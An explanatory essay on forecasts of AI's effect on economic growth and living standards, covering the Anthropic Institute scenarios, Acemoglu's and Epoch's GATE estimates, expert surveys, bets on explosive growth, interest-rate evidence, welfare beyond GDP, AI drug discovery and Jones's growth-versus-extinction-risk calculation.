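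The San Francisco Fed also sees similarities with the early stages of the 1990s productivity surge, when the data were mixed before a sustained period of high growth. Economists recognised that surge only once it was well under way, which is a good reason not to treat today's figures as proof that AI will have little effect. However, the comparison is not evidence for growth of 10% or more, because the 1990s surge did not produce growth that high.

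How long AI raises productivity growth depends on what kind of innovation it turns out to be. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) explains that some innovations raise growth only while they spread, and the effect fades once everyone has them. An AI system that only helped people write emails faster would be of this kind. The effect can last much longer if the technology keeps improving and leads to further innovations, or if it makes research more productive. Faster adoption alone would bring the gains sooner, but growth would stay high only if AI kept being put to new uses or producing new inventions.

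## What do models and forecasters expect by 2030 and 2040?

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. Starting from $31 trillion a year, the US economy would produce a total of about $340 trillion over ten years at 2% growth and about $1,320 trillion at 30%, a difference of nearly a quadrillion dollars.

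Some forecasts give a growth rate, while others give a level, which is how much larger the economy will be in a given year than it would have been without AI. If AI adds one percentage point to growth for four years and then nothing, the economy stays about 4% larger but growth returns to its old rate. Forecasts also differ in whether they measure GDP, GDP per person or total factor productivity.

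### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, contains the most detailed recent projections. It projects the path of the US economy up to the start of 2030 from assumptions about AI. It divides all work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and counts each review separately, because a firm may use AI for some reviews and not for others. AI either helps a person with a piece of work or does it alone.

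| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

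Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the scenario. All three scenarios start from 1.4% in mid-2026, an estimate that combines records of how people use Claude with a Census Bureau survey of firms. Korinek and colleagues assume the 2030 values and attach no probabilities to them.

The gain in total factor productivity is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of work done with AI, times the logarithm of the productivity gain. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. The full model also includes how investment, wages and hiring respond.

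| Result at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital, compared with no AI | | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
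| Total labour income, compared with no AI | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.452 × 1.324 = 0.598, compared with 0.60), and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. This happens because AI counts as capital. When a firm gives a task to AI, everything it used to pay people for that task becomes capital income, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper.

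The scenarios hardly differ until the end of 2027, so economic data from 2026 cannot show which is most accurate. They also leave out robots and assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because rapid progress in robotics could make this assumption unrealistic in later years.

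### The capital behind 15% growth

More than half of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario comes from additional capital rather than higher productivity. Capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so 56% more capital is worth almost two years of output. To add that much in the three and a half years after mid-2026, the United States would have to invest about half of its output in those years, on top of the quarter it would normally invest.

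Foreign investors could pay for part of this. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify the assumption by noting that much of the new capital would be computing power, which investors worldwide finance and companies can build in a year or two.

The model's main scenarios assume that a 1% rise in the price of renting capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. If supply increases by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the path without AI instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% below that path instead of 10% above it. With an unlimited supply of capital, GDP is 43% higher than on the path without AI and the average wage is 30% higher. Nobody has measured this response for an economy with advanced AI, but the shortage of chips that drove up computer prices in 2026 is a reason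 to take the weaker response seriously.

### Why automated research adds so little by 2030

Research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario. This increase is surprisingly small, since Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement.

In the model, the share of GDP spent on research follows the same path with or without AI. AI therefore increases research effort only as much as it increases GDP, by about a third in the extreme scenario. Ideas normally improve labour productivity by 1.67% a year, and the extra research raises this rate to about 2%, which makes very little difference over a year or two. If the higher research effort continued, ideas would eventually be 10% above their path without AI, but this would take decades because ideas become harder to find.

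Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because the model lacks several forms of feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make people better at their tasks but do not enable machines to take over more tasks. The model also assumes the improvement of AI itself, so someone who expects AI research to speed up has to enter a higher productivity gain by hand. It cannot produce the explosions that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study, including the one that takes six years, so its small research effect is not evidence against them.

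The result is very sensitive to research effort. If AI made research effort across the economy ten times as large in mid-2026, instead of a third larger by 2030, the stock of ideas would be about a third above the path without AI by 2030, using the model's own figures for how hard ideas are to find. That is an extreme assumption, because most research outside software needs laboratories, machines and time. But it shows that the effect is small because the model ties research effort to GDP. More than one outside reviewer told Anthropic that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

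### Who built the model

Anthropic sells AI systems and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has an interest in what people expect from AI. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal article on AI and growth, Jones (2026) discloses that Anthropic approached him when the article was already in proof. He has been on leave from Stanford and a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026. His best-known arguments about weak links therefore predate the job, but the scenarios do not. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, provided direction for the project, and Claude was used as a research and writing assistant.

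It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. The extreme scenario's 15% growth might attract investors, but its 18% unemployment among cognitive workers is bad publicity. Daron Acemoglu, Ben Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft without endorsing it. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. The paper lists every assumption, and an online version lets anyone change the main ones.

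### Acemoglu's estimate and the GATE model

Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, gives one of the lowest estimates. In a May 2024 paper, he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years (梁, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. A 14.4% saving on tasks worth 4.6% of the economy gives 0.66%.

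The extreme scenario uses nearly the same formula and gets a gain about twenty times as large, so the low result comes from assuming that AI can profitably do few tasks and saves little on each. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Acemoglu thinks that most of the tasks AI can help with are of low value, or that AI cannot yet do them reliably. This reasonably described the AI systems of early 2024, but a ten-year forecast also has to allow for better ones. The St. Louis Fed's estimate that generative AI had already raised labour productivity by 1.1% by late 2024 suggests that the low result is an underestimate, although the estimate measures a different kind of productivity.

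Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, is at the other end of the range. In the model, investors pay for computing power, which together with better algorithms allows AI to take over more tasks. The extra output then pays for more computing power. The crucial assumption is that enough computing power, used with good enough algorithms, will eventually automate every task.

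The Anthropic model's extreme scenario and GATE project roughly similar growth if AI takes over about 30% of work within a few years. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27% of all work alone by 2030, and the economy grows by 15%. In GATE, growth may exceed 20% at 30% automation. The projections differ more after that, because computing power in GATE can go on to automate the remaining tasks, while AI in the Anthropic model never does physical work.

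The next table compares these results with other published projections. Karger and colleagues cite the figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which University of Pennsylvania economists use to assess policies, and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The figure of 4% by 2040 is the Jones and Tonetti result that Coey criticises. In the last column, figures with a plus sign are percentage points added to growth, and figures without one are total growth rates.

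| Projection | Horizon | What it measures | Level, compared with no AI or the old trend | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | Total factor productivity | 0.66% higher | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2035 | GDP | 1.5% higher | |
| OECD | Ten years | Labour productivity | | +0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Jones and Tonetti, past automation continues | 2040 | GDP per person | 4% higher | 2.3% |
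| Anthropic Institute, modest | 2030 | GDP | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial | 2030 | GDP | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | 2030 | GDP | 32% higher | 15.4% |
| GATE | When AI has automated 30% of tasks | GDP | | Above 20% |

Forecasts with similar levels of GDP or productivity can differ greatly in how fast they grow. The modest scenario raises total factor productivity by 0.7% by 2030, almost the same gain that Acemoglu estimates by 2034. In the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 8% higher than it would be without AI, but it is growing more than twice as fast. If growth stayed at 5.4% until 2040, GDP would by then be about 50% higher than without AI.

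### What economists and AI experts forecast

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that almost all the forecasts from economists and official institutions are for an effect of less than 3% a year, while those from people close to the AI industry are much higher, up to 30%.

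The gap is much smaller in surveys. Karger and colleagues asked economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and ordinary Americans about the future of the US economy. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters usually predict about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2.0% from 2026 to 2040 would make GDP only about 7% larger by the end of that period.

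The 2.5% forecast from AI company staff is surprising because the industry looks nearly unanimous in expecting far more in Cunningham's compilation. This may be because people who expect dramatic growth are more likely to publish a forecast, while a survey also reaches employees who aren't known for bold predictions. But the sample was small. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before much of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

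On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. With moderate progress, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an expert five days, and self-driving taxis could go wherever people can drive. With rapid progress, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cut years of research to months or days, and control robots that can help in any home or factory. This scenario also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people.

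Karger and colleagues then asked what would happen to the economy if AI progress was rapid. Economists expected GDP growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half the decline. Growth of 4% would be unusually high for a rich country, but the United States grew that fast after the Second World War.

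This forecast is hard to reconcile with models in which machines that can do nearly everything lead to far higher growth. The economists may be right that regulation, slow adoption and scarce energy would hold growth back for decades. They were told that the rapid scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. But 2050 is twenty years after the scenario's date, which leaves a lot of time for adoption. Some respondents may have started from familiar growth rates and adjusted them too little. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress also varied much more than their general forecasts, so the median hides a lot of uncertainty.

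According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the institute later found that about four in five people in each group it surveyed thought the world would not look very different by the end of 2030. The question was not directly about GDP, and even the substantial scenario might look familiar to most people in 2030.

Superforecasters have a good general record, so their growth forecasts deserve attention, but Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. This is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI capabilities less, and a weaker reason to distrust their forecasts of how an economy responds to new technology.

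### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how much it would do alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They did not ask about growth, and instead used the answers as inputs to their model.

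The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Opinions varied widely. 39% expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, while 40% thought it never would. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% thought it would save at least half the time.

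In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6% higher than it would be without AI and growth is 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3% to 10%. About a tenth held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

But when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5%. The samples and dates differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people do not connect their expectations about AI to the size of the economy as the model does. They could be overlooking what their own views imply, but it is equally possible that they correctly sense obstacles the model leaves out.

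The 5.3% figure also depends partly on the scenarios, because the model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey did not cover, including how easily the economy can add capital. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about future GDP, but it is useful evidence that ordinary people expect AI to become very capable within a few years.

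### Bets on explosive growth

Some people have bet money on their forecasts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Ben Moll and Andrew Ho win.

The bet requires inflation-adjusted GDP per person in some quarter to be at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. For example, if GDP per person fell from $90,000 to $78,000 and returned to $90,000 a year later, it would have grown by 15.4% in that year but would not meet the condition. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

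MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 in total against the other side's $240,000. At these 4-to-1 odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. If each side expects to gain, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen must put the chance above 20%, and Moll and Ho must put it below. Moll and Imas mention the bet as a sign that they mean what they write, but it also gives Moll a small financial stake in the argument.

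The fast-growth side may need to be more confident than the odds suggest, because it would be paid when people are already much richer. If an extra dollar were then worth only two thirds as much to the winners as it is today, they would need a 27% chance of fast growth to break even. The stakes adjust for inflation but not for this effect. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet that handled it better, also at 4 to 1 odds. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet shares in a stock index fund, which would probably gain value in an economic boom, on whether world output or energy use would rise by 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043.

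In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win around the start of 2030. In the substantial scenario it would probably lose, even though that scenario's 5% growth would be far above Acemoglu's estimate and most economists' forecasts. The result in 2034 will show whether growth has exploded, but it could leave most of the dispute about AI's economic effects open. MacAskill's side could also win because of a single very good year, which would not show that such growth could last.

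### What interest rates reveal about investors' expectations

Extra money is worth less to people when they are richer, so those who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this relationship to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. In their baseline calculation, the inflation-adjusted interest rate equals the growth rate plus one percentage point for impatience, so an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

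If investors had firmly expected AI to make people much richer or to kill everyone soon, they would have seen little point in saving, and long-term interest rates should have been much higher. In the data that Chow and colleagues examined, inflation-adjusted rates had never exceeded 5%.

This is good evidence that investors were not certain of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against a substantial chance of it. The 31% rate applies only if everyone knows what growth will be. If people saving for ten years knew they would end up four times as rich, the interest rate would be 16% under the same assumptions about preferences. If they instead saw a 20% chance of that and an 80% chance of ordinary growth, the rate would be only 4.6%, compared with 3% without AI. Inflation, government debt or an ageing population could easily hide a rise of 1.6 percentage points.

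The argument also depends on who expects to become richer. If investors believed in the extreme scenario, they would expect total labour income to be about the same as without AI. Most workers would then have no reason to save less, and those who feared losing their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Even if read correctly, interest rates reflect only what investors believe, and investors could have underestimated AI along with the superforecasters and the public.

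The same reasoning is a problem for the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. In that scenario, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, while the economy grows 15% a year. Under the rule Chow and colleagues use, savers who expected to share in that growth would demand a return of about 16%. Korinek and colleagues say their model doesn't link growth to the return savers require, and that adding such a link could raise the return substantially. That would make it harder to finance so much new capital.

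### Why the forecasts do not converge

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, most of the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham, by contrast, has argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The survey could separate these two sources of disagreement because every participant gave the chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress and a growth forecast for each.

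An example shows how much these beliefs can matter. Suppose two people expect growth of 4% with rapid AI progress and 2.5% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.65% and 3.25%. Now suppose both give it a 30% chance and still expect 2.5% growth without it, but one expects 4% growth with it and the other 15%. Their forecasts are then 2.95% and 6.25%, which are further apart even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

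Debate has done little to narrow the disagreement among forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 25%, but the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge.

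The essay, by a sceptic of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. People's forecasts come mostly from their starting beliefs, which rest on a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. Economic models such as Jones and Tonetti's cannot settle the matter because they allow both outcomes. Clancy, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, took the sceptical side in a 2023 debate but acknowledged that fairly mainstream growth models imply the explosive growth he doubted.

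People's starting beliefs about growth depend on which period of history they consider relevant. Those who focus on 150 years of steady 2% annual growth in the United States will find 15% almost absurd, while another acceleration will seem less strange to anyone looking at the past 10,000 years, in which growth sped up many times. Two people with these different starting points can agree about what a piece of news means for AI and still disagree widely about what it means for the economy.

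Probability theory shows roughly how strong an argument would have to be to change this. Evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't should raise a 5% estimate of the chance of such growth to about 10%, and a 25% estimate to 40%. Raising the 5% estimate to 25% would require evidence that is more than six times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

The essay is persuasive about why debates fail, but it does not measure how much of the disagreement comes from starting beliefs. Karger and colleagues' result is consistent with its argument but does not prove it. People may disagree about the effects of capable AI because they hold specific views about regulation, robots or energy, which evidence could change. The tournament also took place in 2022, before most of the evidence about modern AI existed.

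Unusually high growth would be much stronger evidence of a coming growth explosion than any argument so far. Suppose the US economy had a 30% chance of growing by more than 5% in some year before 2030 if an explosion was coming, and only a 2% chance otherwise. If it did grow that fast, someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 2.5% should raise it to 28%. If it did not, someone who had put the chance at 25% should lower it only to 19%, because such fast growth was unlikely before 2030 even if an explosion was coming.

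## Would higher output mean better lives?

GDP values what an economy produces at the prices people pay, so it leaves out most things that have no price. If two parents stop looking after their own children and pay each other to do it instead, GDP rises, although the children get the same care. GDP also rises when people pay to prevent or repair harm. In the podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Clearer Thinking, 2026), Anton Korinek gives the example of hiring more security guards because crime has increased. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that accidents and pollution can raise GDP through spending on cleanup, while better health often does not show up in it.

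Korinek still considers GDP a good guide from one year to the next because the things it misses usually change slowly, though AI could change some of them quickly.

### When a service becomes free

Suppose 1,000 people in a town each pay an adviser $100 a year to do their tax return, and the help is worth $150 to each of them. They spend $100,000, which counts towards GDP, and get $50,000 of consumer surplus, the value beyond what they pay. Then a free chatbot can do the returns equally well, and another 1,000 people, to whom the help is worth only $40 each, start using it too. Consumer surplus rises to $190,000, while measured output falls by $100,000.

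Even if the advisers find no other work, the town as a whole is $40,000 better off. If they find work that pays as much as before, GDP returns to its old level and does not reflect the $140,000 gain. Statisticians could treat the chatbot as a fall in the price of tax returns, which would raise inflation-adjusted GDP, but this is hard when a free general-purpose tool replaces many different products.

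Statistics can also miss improvements in quality. The economist Collis estimates that counting the full benefit of smartphone improvements, such as better cameras, would add 0.63 percentage points a year to measured US growth.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus from AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. The researchers picked each person's offer at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average payment users would want.

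In March 2026 this average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Half of the users would have accepted about $11 or less, up from about $3. Multiplying the average by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, far more than the estimated $14 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025. Nguyen's update for July 2026 puts the total at $183 billion, because the number of users had grown since March while the average value per user had fallen only slightly.

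About 12% of users refused even $500, and they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them might have wanted much more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. But the offers were hypothetical, so users gave up no real money by refusing them. Almost half of the users also use AI for work, so GDP may already include part of the benefit.

Even at face value, $183 billion is only about 0.6% of US GDP. Including it would have added roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth over the year to July 2026. Free chatbots are valuable, but counting that value would not turn measured growth into an economic boom.

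AI can also save people time at home, which GDP does not count. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied household internet browsing and expect home use to make up a substantial share of AI's economic impact, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* reports that households seem to spend some of the time they save browsing for fun. The researchers could not see phone use, so more browsing on a computer does not necessarily mean more leisure.

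### Combining consumption, leisure and length of life

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine several of the things people care about in one number. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing whether that means being rich or poor, or dying young. The number λ is the fraction of American consumption that would make life in the United States just as attractive to this person as life in the other country. In the simplest version,

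ln λ = ln(*c*/*c*_US) + (*v* − *v*_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US) + *u* × (*e* − *e*_US)/*e*_US

Here *c* is average consumption, *v* is the value of leisure, σ measures how unequal consumption is, and *e* is life expectancy. The last term multiplies the percentage difference in life expectancy by *u*, the value of a year of life in the other country. Inequality lowers λ because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

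In 2005 France's GDP per person was 67% of the American level, and its consumption per person was 60%. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 in the United States, and had less inequality. Counting each of these differences adds roughly ten percentage points to the consumption figure, which brings French living standards to 92% of the American level.

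Counting longer lives also makes past progress look faster. In the countries Jones and Klenow studied, income grew an average of 2.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while their measure of welfare grew 3.1%.

The distinction between output and consumption matters when growth is very fast, because building machines quickly takes a lot of investment. If GDP doubles while investment rises from a quarter to half of output, consumption rises by only a third. Jones and Klenow's measure is less useful for judging the loss of jobs. It counts all time away from work as leisure or work at home, so someone who loses a job to AI is counted as gaining leisure even if that person wanted to keep working. The measure also leaves out illness, the natural environment, safety and political freedom.

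### Ten times the income

Economists use a number called risk aversion, or γ, to describe how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 helps as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

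The next table shows how much better a year of life becomes if everyone's consumption rises, counting being dead as zero. It uses the assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six years of consumption.

| Consumption rises to | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | +12% | +8% | +6% |
| 10 times | +38% | +15% | +8% |
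| 50 times | +65% | +16% | +8% |
| Infinity | No limit | +17% | +8% |

A tenfold rise in income therefore makes a year of life only 8 to 38% better, depending on the assumed value of life.

Surveys suggest that more money continues to help people at high incomes. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but that day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in the moods that more than 30,000 working adults reported on their phones. Kahneman, Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers reanalysed those reports and concluded in 2023 that mood levels off only among the least happy fifth of people. For most others it keeps improving, though each equal improvement takes a larger increase in income than the last.

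These studies compare richer and poorer people at a single point in time. Some of the benefit of a high income may come from having more than others, which not everyone can gain through growth.

### Land and status

Machines cannot make more land within walking distance of a city centre or a good beach. If a town has 100 houses by the sea and everyone's income rises tenfold, families will bid up the prices, but only 100 of them can live there.

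Suppose households spend 30% of their money on a good location, and AI gives them ten times as much of everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, they are as well off as if they had five times as much of everything, including location. If it is 0.5, the multiple is only 2.7. Faster transport, taller buildings and remote work can create more good locations, but local rules often limit new construction.

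Status is even harder to increase for everyone, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things people value partly because others don't have them, such as a place at the most prestigious university. If every family buys better tutoring to compete for the same number of places, GDP rises but no more students get in. The students may still learn more from the tutoring.

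### Can AI compress a century of medicine?

Health has neither of these problems, because a cure is worth just as much to a patient when everyone else can have it, and an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make life only 17% better. Living 17% longer, or about 13 extra years, would do as much good if people valued later years as highly as earlier ones. Whether AI greatly improves health therefore probably matters more for living standards than whether it makes people five or ten times richer.

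In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once there is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI that can plan and direct laboratory work. He expects the results to include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years.

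Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Amodei does not expect a hundredfold acceleration, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

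### From discovery to patient

To develop a drug, researchers usually look for a target in the body, such as a protein involved in a disease, and design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, and then in three phases of human trials. In Phase I, they check its safety, usually in 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with the alternatives in up to 3,000 patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve it.

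AI has already shortened the work that comes before clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used it to find a target for a serious lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. This took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered Phase I, its first human trial, in 2021. It later showed promising effects on lung function, but in a trial with only 71 patients, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Five years after the first human trial began, the drug still has no US approval.

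Clinical trials take much longer than the steps of drug development that AI has sped up. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of trials for a cancer drug. If the earlier work takes four and a half years, cutting it to one and a half would shorten the total from 15.3 years to 12.3, or by about a fifth, and even doing it instantly would save less than 30%.

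Trials have not been getting faster either. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that drug development in 2025 was as slow as at any time in the past decade. Trials lasted longer, partly because of slow recruitment, and companies left longer gaps between trials. AI may help companies find patients and plan the next trial sooner.

AI could also save time and money by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-designed molecules had completed Phase I and 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with a historical success rate of 40 to 65%. Roland gives a more recent rate of 75% for small companies that use AI, well above that of similar companies that do not. But in Phase II, AI-designed drugs succeed about as often as others, around 40% of the time. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase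 I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing safe molecules but not at choosing targets.

If success in Phase I rises from 50% to 85% and success in Phase II stays at 40%, the share of molecules that reach Phase III rises from 20% to 34%. A Boston Consulting Group analysis described in ProMarket also finds a positive but modest overall effect. Even this gain is uncertain, because the samples are small and most AI-designed drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

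By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists zasocitinib as the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. The drug's developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people dispute whether AI discovered it.

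This record is weak evidence against Amodei's prediction. The drugs now in trials come from AI tools that are several years old and did only part of the research, while his prediction is about AI that does nearly all of it. The length of trials is a more serious problem for the prediction. If a drug takes 12 years, twenty years is enough to learn from one generation of drugs but only to begin testing the next.

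Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a drug has twice the effect, researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. Regulators approved COVID vaccines within nine months, and he thinks very effective drugs could take about a year. That timeline is plausible for an aggressive cancer, where a large benefit soon becomes visible, but less so for preventing Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds, who might not become ill for decades. For drugs against ageing, Amodei thinks the most important need may be biomarkers, measurements such as blood tests that would show early whether a treatment works.

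### Living to 150

Amodei extrapolates the figure of 150 years from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood. Saving a newborn can add 70 years or more of life, far more than curing cancer in an 80-year-old, who will probably die of something else before long.

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give people the death rates of those eight years younger, and they would live about eight years longer. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would take about nine halvings, or a 500-fold reduction in risk. So cures for individual diseases are very unlikely to be enough, and treatments would have to slow ageing itself. The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2024, after finding that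 gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

Amodei points out that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. That makes slower human ageing conceivable, but treatments that work in rats often fail in people. Nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within twenty years, since someone who is 80 now would only be 100. The first sign of success would be falling death rates among older people. Even eight extra years would be worth about $2 million per person, using Jones's value of $250,000 per year of life.

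### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones uses the value of life to work out how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

A year of life is now worth six years of consumption, which is below the threshold of 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

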